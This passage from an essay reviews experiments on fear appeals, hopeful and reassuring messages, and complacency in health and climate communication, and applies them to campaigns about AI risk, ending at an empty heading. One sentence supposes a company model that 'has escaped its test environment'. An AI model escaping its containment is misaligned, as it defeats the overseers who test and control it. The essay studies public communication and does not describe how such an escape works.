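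An average effect can hide cases where frightening messages fail. In one of the studies, an experiment on bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, some people were given a frightening message that said getting help would be easy, and others were given one that said it would probably be difficult. Compared with people who saw a less frightening message, those told it would be easy did much more of what the message recommended (*d* = 1.40), while those told it would probably be difficult did less (*d* = −0.60). Witte would expect this pattern, although each comparison involved only 22 people.

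Most of the evidence also concerns immediate reactions. Where Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded the timing, about four fifths of the samples had their outcome measured on the same day as the message. Effects were no smaller in the 27 samples measured more than two weeks later, but those studies used different messages and asked for different actions, so they don't show how quickly any one warning wears off.

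### The dispute over behaviour

Critics think much of this research is too weak to support its conclusions. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did, and six studies qualified. Raising either one changed behaviour only when the other was high (*d* = 0.31 for threat, *d* = 0.71 for efficacy).

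This result is closer to Witte's model than the larger analysis was, because a frightening message without efficacy had no effect in these studies. But the result doesn't show that such messages backfire, and six studies are too few to establish or rule out a small harmful effect.

People who run health campaigns have to decide whether to use fear appeals, and they disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while another American body, the Drug Free Action Alliance, considers them ineffective. More studies may not settle the disagreement if they measure only attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved both. Only one of the 54 checked whether people got vaccinated, and it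 found that the fear appeal made no difference.

### A remedy that works, or a remedy that is easy

Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as giving efficacy information if it told people either that they could take the recommended action or that the action would work. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, looking only at intentions and behaviour. Warnings that said the action would work had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for warnings that didn't mention whether it would. Telling people they could take the action made almost no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without).

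Witte and others had argued that a warning needs both kinds of reassurance. The finding that only one matters is less certain than it appears from the numbers, because it rests mostly on comparisons between different studies. Bigsby and Albarracín found just one experiment that varied the two independently. Self-efficacy also plausibly matters less for many health messages, since people already know they can walk into a clinic.

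If the finding carries over to AI, campaigners may be reassuring people about the wrong thing. A web page with a representative's phone number and a script makes calling easier, but someone who doubts that calls matter would get more from an account of a bill that changed after constituents called.

Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at warnings that cast doubt on the recommended precaution, such as a message that people could catch HIV even while using a condom. In 17 comparisons with such messages, the average effect was still positive, at 0.23. In the ten comparisons where the warning described the action as difficult, it was 0.09, too close to zero to count as an effect, so on average people didn't give up in either case.

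The effect of warnings depended heavily on the topic, averaging 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, disease or weight. For environmental subjects the average was 0.06, based on 11 comparisons. One likely reason is that people can protect themselves by getting vaccinated but can't noticeably change the climate by giving up their cars. AI is much more like the climate in this respect, because people who fear superintelligence can't buy protection from it for their own households. The large effects in health campaigns are therefore a poor guide to what warnings about AI will do.

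### Frightening people about the climate

The slogan "fear won't do it" comes from the title of a 2009 article by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, who studied how people responded to pictures and icons of climate change. Frightening ones caught people's attention but were generally poor at making them feel personally engaged. Nonthreatening images connected to their everyday lives worked better. Because the study was about people's sense of engagement, it doesn't show whether frightened people later do less.

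*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested behaviour as well as opinion among 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One exercise described the consequences of climate change in order to arouse negative emotions. All participants then reported their beliefs, which policies they supported, and whether they would share a fact about climate change on social media. Finally, they could do a dull task, searching through numbers for certain combinations. For each page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a tree to be planted.

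The gloomy message had different effects on different outcomes:

- It raised willingness to share by about 12 percentage points, the largest gain of any exercise, and did so even among people who doubted climate change.
- It lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.
- It reduced the number of trees people earned.

The fall in tree planting may reflect tiredness as well as despair. Vlasceanu and colleagues discuss the possibility that people who have just read about an overwhelming problem think planting a few trees is futile, a reaction known as learned helplessness. But three other exercises also reduced tree planting, including an invitation to work together and a letter telling a child what the writer was doing for the planet, neither of which is a doom message. The doom message and these three were all among the longer exercises,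 and the tree planting always came last, so some participants had probably run out of patience. Some of the negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for the time each exercise took, but they couldn't say how much was due to tiredness and how much to despair.

The sharing result may be the more useful one for AI. Coxon's posts spread very quickly, which fits the idea that alarmed people share things more readily. But in Vlasceanu and colleagues' experiment, the exercise that most increased willingness to share a climate fact also reduced the work people did afterwards. A large audience is therefore poor evidence that anyone in it will act.

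The researchers also point to a separate experiment that asked academics and members of the public to forecast some of these results. Nobody predicted the effects on tree planting better than a simple rule such as assuming the messages would do nothing. This is some reason to doubt confident claims that a warning will make people act or give up.

### Seventeen messages, one experiment

One person can plant trees alone, but much of what AI campaigners want is political action. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate*, tested messages meant to prompt that kind of action on 31,324 US residents. They invited researchers to submit messages, chose 16 with an advisory board's help, and added the letter to a child as a benchmark. The control group watched a five-minute video about tying knots.

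Participants then had several opportunities to act, in random order. Goldwert and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 and averaged related answers into broader scores. The public score, for example, combined signing up for climate newsletters, sharing a video, and promising to attend a march or start a conversation. The researchers also separately analyzed two actions people took on the spot, writing to a representative and donating money.

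| Outcome | Most effective message | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Public advocacy score | Collective efficacy with emotional benefits | 10 points |
| Political advocacy score | Collective efficacy with emotional benefits | 6 points |
| Financial advocacy score | Keeping America's nature pure and sacred | 6 points |
| Promises to fly less and eat less beef | Correcting beliefs about the personal costs of climate change | 6 points |
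| Writing a letter to a representative | Protecting the environment as a patriotic duty | Odds 1.27 times as high |
| Donating to environmental organisations | Keeping America's nature pure and sacred | 7 points |

The message on collective efficacy described how the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign group, helped get climate policies into the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. It also told readers that taking action could make them happier and connect them with other people, then asked them to write about such experiences. Follow-up experiments suggested that most of the gain came from stronger beliefs that action works, but that the two parts of the message worked better together than either did alone.

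A ten-point rise on this scale means that the average score rose by 0.10, not that ten more people in every hundred joined a movement. Promises and actions count equally towards the score, and promises were far more common. In the control group, 65 per cent of people committed to attending climate marches, but only 22 per cent said they had signed up for a newsletter and 19 per cent said they had signed a petition.

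The patriotic message was nowhere near the top on the combined scores, but it did best when the researchers counted letters that they actually delivered. About 41 per cent of the control group wrote a letter, and the patriotic message made the odds 1.27 times as high, which brings the figure to roughly 47 per cent. The result hardly changed when Goldwert and colleagues counted only letters that favoured climate action. An AI campaigner who picked the message with the best score for public advocacy might therefore pick the wrong one for getting people to write to their senators.

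One of the messages combined a threat with efficacy, as Witte recommends. It described stronger hurricanes, failing food supplies and heat waves, said that the poor, the old and children would suffer most though they had done least to cause the problem, and presented possible solutions. Goldwert and colleagues call it comparatively less effective, and think efficacy works better alongside positive emotions than negative ones. That interpretation is reasonable, but the message was also about injustice, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of fear. The result also doesn't show that the message discouraged anyone, only that it was less effective than the best one.

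Some of the successful messages were also alarming in places. The one about purity told people that pollution was spoiling the national parks and that they must fight it "before it is too late", but it went on to describe the treasures they could protect. The one about personal costs asked people to write about how climate change might disrupt their lives, then turned to what people could achieve together.

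The effects also differed by party. Many of the messages influenced Democrats, but most had little effect on Republicans. One exception was the purity message, which raised Republicans' financial score by 7 points. People in the US are still forming their views about AI, and it's unclear whether they will divide by party in the same way.

Two weeks later Goldwert and colleagues invited everyone back. About a quarter returned, and among them no message had a detectable effect on advocacy. With so few people, the follow-up could easily have missed a real effect. Although the experiment was one of the largest in the field, it doesn't firmly establish whether the gains lasted.

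### Imagining the worst

Fear was more effective in a climate experiment that made the threat personal. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues randomly assigned 7,624 US adults to one of 17 exercises or a control group, then asked how much more or less they intended to do things such as driving less and volunteering. The most effective exercise was to imagine, in detail, living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. It made people more afraid and angrier, raised their sense of risk, and increased their intentions to act both alone and with others. Imagining a good future brought about by such action did not reliably increase intentions.

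The bad future was preventable, so people had a reason to be angry. Anger tends to push people towards a problem, while fear alone often makes them back away. People have less reason to be angry when they picture a disaster that nobody could have stopped.

Sinclair and colleagues also told some participants how much various actions would cut emissions. This convinced them that the actions mattered more, but they didn't reliably intend to do more. Bigsby and Albarracín, by contrast, found that people respond to news that a remedy works. Their readers had just been frightened, whereas Sinclair and colleagues gave the figures without a warning, which may explain the difference. Peters, Ruiter and Kok also found that efficacy changes behaviour only when the threat is high. That doesn't explain why Goldwert and colleagues' message about the Sunrise Movement worked without a frightening passage,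 though a story about people winning is probably more stirring than a table of carbon savings. Sinclair and colleagues measured only intentions, which were much easier to change than behaviour in the vaccination research.

### When the good outcome seems out of reach

People who think disaster is inevitable may be calm, so it helps to measure how likely people think a good outcome is, as well as how frightened they are. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) measured both in an experiment with 1,654 American parents, reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. All the parents read about two versions of 2050, one in which the public had backed strong climate policy and one in which it had not. The control group read a factual report. Other parents read AI-written letters in the voice of either a stranger living in 2050 or their own child as an adult.

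Both kinds of letter made parents feel considerably more empathy for people living in 2050. They did not make parents more fearful, hopeful, guilty or motivated to act, or change their support for a package of climate policies. The share of letter readers who gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity was 3 to 4 percentage points higher than in the control group, but a difference that small could be due to chance. A letter from one's own child had no more effect than a letter from a stranger.

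The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale when the writer was a stranger and by 0.30 when the writer was the reader's child. Powdthavee and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance and treat it cautiously. Their best guess is that showing two vivid futures side by side made the better one look harder to reach.

They also compared parents' expectations with their support for climate policy. Support was higher by about a quarter of a point for each point of likelihood parents gave the good future, and by a little less for each point they gave the bad one. So parents who thought success unlikely tended to support policy less. Fatalists both expect disaster and think success unlikely, and in surveys it would be easy to mistake them for people who are merely worried.

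The correlation doesn't establish that the belief caused the opinion, since someone who dislikes carbon taxes has a motive for thinking they won't work. Even if the belief did cause the opinion, the effect here would be small. If each one-point fall in likelihood lowered policy support by a quarter of a point, a fall of 0.42 would lower it by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

One weakness in the experiment affects all of these results. Powdthavee and colleagues kept only parents who had opened both futures, as planned, but this left 659 people in the control group and only 480 among those who heard from their own child. Parents who found the personal letter creepy or upsetting may have quit, and they could be the same people whom a vivid warning discourages.

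### What "doom makes people give up" gets right and wrong

Warnings don't generally make people give up. They usually move people slightly in the direction the speaker wants, and nobody has found a way to make them backfire reliably across studies. Fear doesn't necessarily stop people from acting, and the strongest exercise in Sinclair and colleagues' experiment was a frightening one. People who tell AI researchers to stop mentioning extinction because it paralyses the public are claiming more than the evidence supports.

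The slogan is right that a frightening message should also tell people what they can do. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, fear appeals had roughly twice the effect when they included this kind of information, and in the strictest studies they had no effect without it. The slogan is also right that attention can mislead, since a message can make people more willing to share information without making them more willing to work on the problem.

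But almost none of these studies tested the message that disaster will come whatever people do. A fear appeal gives advice by definition, and even the HIV message that cast doubt on condoms didn't tell readers they would be infected whatever they did. Yudkowsky and Soares' book is an ordinary fear appeal, since it describes a catastrophe and recommends a treaty that would prevent it. Other AI messages come much closer to saying that disaster is unavoidable. Coxon's posts gave lab staff something to do but gave the public only the threat. Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5 per cent goes further, because it implies that the treaty will almost certainly not happen. Research on fear appeals doesn't show how such a message affects people, and the nearest evidence, from the parents who came to think the good future less likely, is a correlation.

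The experiments also lasted only minutes. Participants read one gloomy page, while an alignment researcher may read such pages every day for years, among colleagues who do the same. Repetition might reduce the fear or turn it into a settled belief that nothing works. It could also lead people to make a career of the subject, as it seems to have done for MIRI's staff. No one has randomly assigned people to years of bad news, so the claim that warnings of disaster exhaust people over time is neither confirmed nor refuted.

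A speaker who believes the danger is great can follow this evidence and still say how likely she thinks disaster is. She can then name an action, explain why it could work, and describe a time when something like it did. With AI, the explanation is the hardest part, because campaigners have few victories to point to and honest people disagree about which actions would help. A campaigner who invents a remedy to keep her audience hopeful will lose their trust when it fails.

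## Whether reassurance makes people stop trying

Campaigners who try not to frighten people may lead them to relax instead, by saying that things are going well or that capable people are dealing with the problem. Lamb and colleagues list technological optimism among the excuses for delay, but they did not measure whether hearing it changes what people do. Other researchers have measured this, again mostly with messages about climate change, and their results depend heavily on what people are hopeful about.

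### Good news about emissions

According to Hornsey and Fielding (2016), global carbon emissions did not grow in 2014, for the first time in 40 years. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, they tested whether such news makes people more eager to help.

Hornsey and Fielding first surveyed 574 people. Those with stronger negative emotions about climate change were much more motivated to do something about it and felt more able to, while hope was much more weakly linked to both. The researchers then gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Compared with the pessimistic group, the optimistic group thought climate change was less of a risk to them, felt less distressed and were less motivated to cut emissions. The optimistic message did not make people feel more capable, as its advocates had hoped it would, and the pessimistic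 message did not make them feel helpless. The British Psychological Society describes a later study with a similar result, in which climate appeals with pessimistic endings raised people's sense of risk.

Hornsey and Fielding explain their result by proposing that good news lowers people's sense of risk, which lowers their distress and, in turn, their motivation. They randomly assigned only the message, and inferred the later steps from correlations among people's answers. Their main comparison is between good news and bad news, so some of the gap in motivation may exist because the bad news raised it, rather than because the good news lowered it.

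*Hopium or empowering hope* (2023) suggests that this is at least part of the explanation. This meta-analysis of 46 studies ("hopium" is slang for hope that works like opium) compared hopeful messages with neutral ones where studies included them. Twelve of the hopeful messages tried to convince people that society could deal with climate change, for example by describing recent policies. These messages barely changed engagement on average (*d* = 0.05).

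Hopeful messages of all kinds had an average effect of 0.08, but the researchers estimated that the true effect of any particular message could lie anywhere from −0.31 to 0.48. Three messages about keeping the environment as it is had the lowest average (−0.19). Those studies compared the hopeful message with a description of severe damage rather than with a neutral group, which leaves the same doubt as in Hornsey and Fielding's experiment. Two messages about what readers could do themselves averaged 0.18. A message of this kind might tell people that a government agency was likely to take citizens' comments into account. Two longer experiences, such as a training programme, averaged 0.49. Both results fit the success of Goldwert and colleagues' message about collective efficacy, but each rests on only two studies.

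After the researchers removed one unusual study, the messages that raised hope the most were not the ones that raised engagement the most. Hope may therefore have been a side effect of the successful messages. Also, 21 of the 24 experiments measured engagement right after the message, so they can't show whether hope keeps people engaged for longer, as many of its advocates claim.

### Leaving it to science

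Faith that somebody else will solve a problem is a more specific kind of reassurance. *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012) reports four small experiments, run with Meijers, on whether faith in science makes people stop trying. In three of them, students read one of two invented newspaper articles. One described rapid scientific progress, with better treatments for cancer and HIV, electric cars and floating cities. The other described progress as real but often too slow to solve urgent problems.

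Students who read about rapid progress were less likely to think that chance rules people's lives. In one experiment with 41 students, this group also expressed weaker environmental attitudes and chose about two organic products out of six on an imaginary shopping trip, compared with three for the other group. In the last experiment, 84 students imagined managing a factory and decided how much of the time to run expensive filters that reduced its pollution. Some first recalled an event they had fully controlled.

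| | Read that science is progressing fast | Read that progress is too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chose straight away | 70% of the time | 83% of the time |
| First recalled being in control | 76% of the time | 72% of the time |

Rutjens' explanation is that people need to feel that the world is orderly, and can get this feeling either from their own actions or from something outside them, such as God or science. If science seems to have everything under control, they have less need to act. This would also explain why the article made no difference to students who had just remembered being in control. The fall from 83 to 72 per cent counts against the idea that making people feel capable will always make them do more, although each of the four groups had only about 21 people.

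The thesis chapter is titled "Questioning science fosters sustainable behavior", and the published version is *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014). The experiments in the thesis fit both titles equally well. The optimistic and doubtful articles had different effects, but no student read a neutral article, so the experiments can't show whether the optimistic one reduced effort or the doubtful one increased it.

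### Leaving it to the government

In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, Shepherd and Kay (2012) predicted that people who find an issue too complicated would feel dependent on the government, then trust it more, and then avoid information that might undermine that trust.

In the first experiment, 48 Canadian students read about two experimental energy sources in either plain language or jargon. Those who read the jargon understood less but trusted the government more to manage the technology (6.3 against 5.4 on a nine-point scale). One might expect less trust, since a complicated technology is harder to manage.

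Another experiment tested the whole sequence on 58 Canadians during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Half read a simple description of the economy and half a complicated one. Those who read the simple version ticked an average of 7 out of 18 things they could do to get through the recession, while those who read the complicated version ticked 5. The second group also thought the public depended more on the government, trusted the government more, and were more eager to avoid hearing about the economy.

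Urgency made the avoidance worse. Shepherd and Kay told some of 163 Americans that the country had 240 years of oil left and the rest that it had only 40. Among those who heard 40, people who found energy policy complicated were more likely to want to avoid bad news about oil. Among those who heard 240, the connection was too weak to distinguish from chance. In a similar experiment, 197 Americans rated how much they wanted to read various articles about the economy. A complicated description of the economy made the people hit hardest by the recession less interested, but only in articles with gloomy or vague headlines. It made people the recession had hardly affected more interested in the gloomy ones.

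These studies are clever, but their results are fragile. If the true effect were as large as the one in the first experiment, an experiment with 48 people would still miss it nearly half the time. A run of successes with samples this small suggests that the published effects are larger than the real ones. Shepherd and Kay also measured whether people wanted to know about a problem, not whether they did anything about it. They later applied the idea to the 2010 BP oil spill in *When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters* (2014), arguing that people may use government as a psychological crutch.

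### Hope that people will act, and hope that they needn't

People who hope their town will build flood defences have more reason to go to the council meeting than people who hope the river won't rise. The psychologist Maria Ojala (2012) studied a similar difference among 723 Swedish teenagers and 381 young adults. According to *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*, a summary by the environmental educators' association NAAEE, she separated "constructive" hope from hope based on denying that the problem is serious. Young people with more constructive hope did more for the environment, even after Ojala adjusted for their values, knowledge and social influences. Those with more denial-based hope did less, though after the same adjustments the link was clear only among the teenagers.

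In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019) divided doubt in the same way. They first asked Americans who accepted that global warming was happening what made them hopeful or doubtful that people could reduce it. The most common doubt was that most people don't treat it as a priority, and only 6 per cent of those who answered said it was too late. The researchers then turned the answers into statements and asked 1,310 people how far they agreed. The table shows how agreement correlated with supporting climate policy and intending to take political action, from −1 (a perfect negative link) through 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect positive link).

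| Belief | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | About 0.2 |
| False hope | We needn't worry, because nature, or science and technology, will solve it | Between −0.30 and −0.44 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to take action | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late to do anything | Between −0.30 and −0.44 |

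Constructive hope was more strongly linked to political intentions among people who also had a lot of constructive doubt. The people most ready to act therefore tended to think that success was possible and that others were not doing enough. False hope and fatalistic doubt were correlated (0.64), although one sounds optimistic and the other pessimistic. People who think nature will put things right and people who think it is too late can both believe that nothing people do will matter.

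The negative figures need some caution because the statements about false hope begin "We don't need to worry". They therefore partly measure complacency itself, and complacent people are bound to support less action. A person can also hope that technology will solve a problem and still worry about it. *Hopium or empowering hope* grouped hopes for scientific and political solutions with other hopes about goals and solutions. Hopes in this group correlated positively with engagement (0.25). Hope about taking action oneself or with others had a stronger positive correlation (0.40), and hope based on denial had a negative one (−0.40).

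All the findings about kinds of hope are correlational, so people's actions and attitudes may shape their hope, rather than the reverse. *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective* (2023) reports that taking part in collective action can produce constructive hope. People who dislike climate policy for other reasons may also find it comfortable to believe that nature will cope.

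### A technology that might replace the effort

Insurers use the term "moral hazard" for the risk that a driver with full cover will take less care over where he parks. Critics of geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) use the same term for their fear that people will stop supporting emissions cuts once they hear that technology could cool the planet. That message is the closest experimental parallel to telling people that AI will do the safety research, because both offer a technical substitute for work people would rather avoid.

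Some studies find that reassurance weakens support for cutting emissions. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, gave 984 American adults information about ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Learning about some of the methods made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly lowered support for policies to cut emissions. Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that an extremely optimistic description of geoengineering, which suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more", lowered that support among conservatives and non-conservatives alike. A more moderate description in the same experiment had no such effect.

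Hart, Raimi, Campbell-Arvai and Wolske ran two further experiments on carbon removal and found very small or no effects on support for climate policy. *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*, from the University of Michigan policy centre CLOSUP, reports that one experiment was part of a national survey and the other varied whether people also read about heat waves, floods and other effects of climate change. Much the same team had reported the original effect, so these results are strong evidence against a large one.

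In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner ran sponsored Facebook posts in the name of a large American environmental group, with its permission. About 340,000 people saw the posts. Some asked whether clean technology could help with climate change, and others asked the same about solar geoengineering, which would reflect sunlight away from the Earth. Merk and Wagner counted how many people "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. In the largest audience, 1.68 per cent of those who saw a post about clean technology and "sensible policy" liked the page, against 1.51 per cent for the geoengineering version, a difference that could be due to chance. They found little effect in either direction, except with extreme messengers and framings.

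A like takes almost no effort, so this experiment could miss a change in something harder, such as voting for a carbon tax. A Harvard programme on solar geoengineering, which Wagner co-directed, also helped pay for the research. But Merk had earlier found the reverse of moral hazard in an experiment with about 650 people in Germany, in which learning about solar geoengineering made them more willing to pay to offset their emissions. One explanation is that the idea frightened them, because they thought climate change must be bad if scientists were seriously considering spraying acid into the stratosphere.

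These studies disagree less than they seem to. A technology is most likely to weaken support for other measures when a speaker presents it as a replacement for them, or when it makes the danger seem smaller. People who get a balanced account that includes the risks mostly don't change their minds about cutting emissions.

### Reassuring stories about AI

Accounts of alignment by default contain both kinds of optimism. The strong claim, that nobody needs to do anything special, resembles the description of geoengineering that lowered support for other measures. The weak claim is closer to a mixture of constructive hope and constructive doubt, since it attributes progress to work that people could stop doing. A title closer to Garriga-Alonso's view would have described alignment as going well so far and named the people who have to keep working on it.

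An audience can be right to relax. If alignment really has become easier, a student who hears this and decides to work on preventing bioterrorism has made good use of the information. A fall in motivation would clearly be a bad result in a climate experiment, but in an AI experiment it could reflect either complacency or good sense.

The story about a careful company leaves the public with one important job, noticing if the company stops being careful. Rutjens' experiments suggest that people do less when a capable outsider seems to have things under control, but the samples are too small to be strong evidence. Shepherd and Kay's experiments are a little more useful here because they measured whether people wanted to know about the problem. A company that explains its safety work in terms of perplexity and reinforcement learning may win trust partly because readers can't follow the explanation.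 Outside evaluators could counter this by publishing a page of plain conclusions with each technical report, including anything the company did badly.

The effect on researchers could matter more than the effect on the public. Little changes if a member of the public becomes slightly less enthusiastic about AI safety, but a gifted engineer who decides that Anthropic has the problem covered may spend her career on something else. The experiments provide almost no evidence about people like her, because most of the 46 studies in the meta-analysis sampled students or the general public, and only one sampled climate activists.

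When a story says governments will step in, Shepherd and Kay's work suggests that voters will avoid learning about AI if it seems both urgent and too technical to understand, trusting that officials are dealing with it. Legislators may feel just as lost, and they have no higher government to rely on. They might trust the companies instead, which would fit the White House's preference for letting the industry police itself, although Shepherd and Kay tested only students and members of the public. Staff who brief a legislator could make this less likely by explaining in plain terms the decision she faces, such as whether a company should have to stop training a model that has escaped its test environment.

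## What experiments on AI messages have found

People may not react to AI as they do to cigarettes or climate change, so the most relevant evidence comes from the few studies that have tested messages about AI itself. Most measure opinions within minutes of people seeing the message, and several come from people who want the public to worry more about AI.

### Frightening and hopeful articles

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI risk or to join a control group. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe because people misuse it or it gets out of control. The frightening article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

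The frightening article raised people's sense of risk the most, followed by the mixed one. The frightening article increased the share who called the risk of extinction "extremely high" from 2 to 9 per cent, and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. It would probably have had a larger effect if readers had found it as credible as the others.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI compared with the control group. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that warnings are more persuasive when they include a statement that the remedy is effective. The frightening article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in some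 AI development. Support for a pause was higher among readers who felt afraid and lower among those who felt hopeful. The frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about the risks or start a conversation about them.

So including some hope probably doesn't weaken a campaign for a regulator, but it might weaken a campaign for a pause. Roniger advises caution, because this was her first study of this kind and she tested many things without firm hypotheses. Commenting on her results, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of these risks, pointed out that she used only one article for each tone. Some other feature of the articles could therefore explain the differences. Roniger also randomised which article people read but not how they felt, so the links with fear and with faith in regulation are correlations.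 None of the articles said that disaster was certain or that readers could relax, so the experiment compares tones of warning and doesn't test fatalism or complacency.

### Extinction, jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about the dangers of AI on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling.

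Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

This method ranks messages only against one another. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so wins minus losses across all 18 messages must add up to zero. Some messages would have negative scores even if every message made people more willing to act. The result is compatible with Roniger's because an article about extinction can move people more than reading nothing would, yet interest them less than an article about their jobs. The ranking also records what people find persuasive, without requiring them to sign anything.

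Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction messages did poorly because people are reluctant to think about death and struggle to relate to a danger they have never experienced. They acknowledge that they haven't tested either explanation on AI. They also have a stake in the answer, since two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. They plan to start with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules, such as independent audits and liability, that would also guard against catastrophe. They concede that such a campaign could end with only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

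Their focus groups revealed a bigger problem for the plan. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This resembles the individualism in Lamb and colleagues' list of excuses for delay, except that the people at risk were applying it to themselves. The message that scored best might therefore lead worried workers to retrain instead of contacting their senators.

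Some critics also object that extinction stories distract from the harm AI already does. James O'Sullivan, for example, has made this complaint about talk of superintelligence. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a version of this claim in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

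Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on worries about present harms, which people considered more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In one experiment, people who read the existential risk headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this did not happen in a larger follow-up experiment.

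This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both. It is weaker evidence against O'Sullivan, because newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Either could neglect present harms even if every reader and voter still cared about them.

### Making catastrophe believable

Many people who hear about catastrophic risk don't find it plausible. The research firm Engagious encountered this in the summer of 2026, when it held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they were reacting. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests.

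In July the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August the details of the break-in at Hugging Face had emerged, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. The new script was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident before, which is a problem for the view that a warning shot will bring governments to act, because an accident can't frighten voters who don't know about it.

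The comparison is not a controlled experiment. Between the rounds, Engagious also began to acknowledge that the risks sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes might have made the message more persuasive. Engagious reports no scores or participant numbers, so "much more persuasive" is its own judgement.

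*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests that a story doesn't have to be true to be compelling. Participants read several short accounts of harm from AI. The most compelling, about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was invented, while the others came from news reports. In both that account and the Hugging Face story, something happens to someone in particular, whereas an executive's warning describes nothing that a listener can picture.

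People who attended a public event on AI risk also found catastrophe more believable afterward. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

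The typical (median) estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9, because most people didn't change their answer. Those who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
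|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row covers only ten people, two of whom changed their minds. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, there was no comparison group, and people who had just listened to him may have felt they ought to agree. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 per cent of them already thought reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

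The question asked people to assume that AI companies would go on largely unimpeded, so it measured something close to the book's conditional claim, not how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Someone who raised her estimate from 50 to 70 per cent might have come away despairing or determined to restrain the companies. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent, which fits determination better than despair. But agreeing with a sentence takes little effort, and Kestin and Soares didn't ask what people intended to do.

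### Whom people hold responsible

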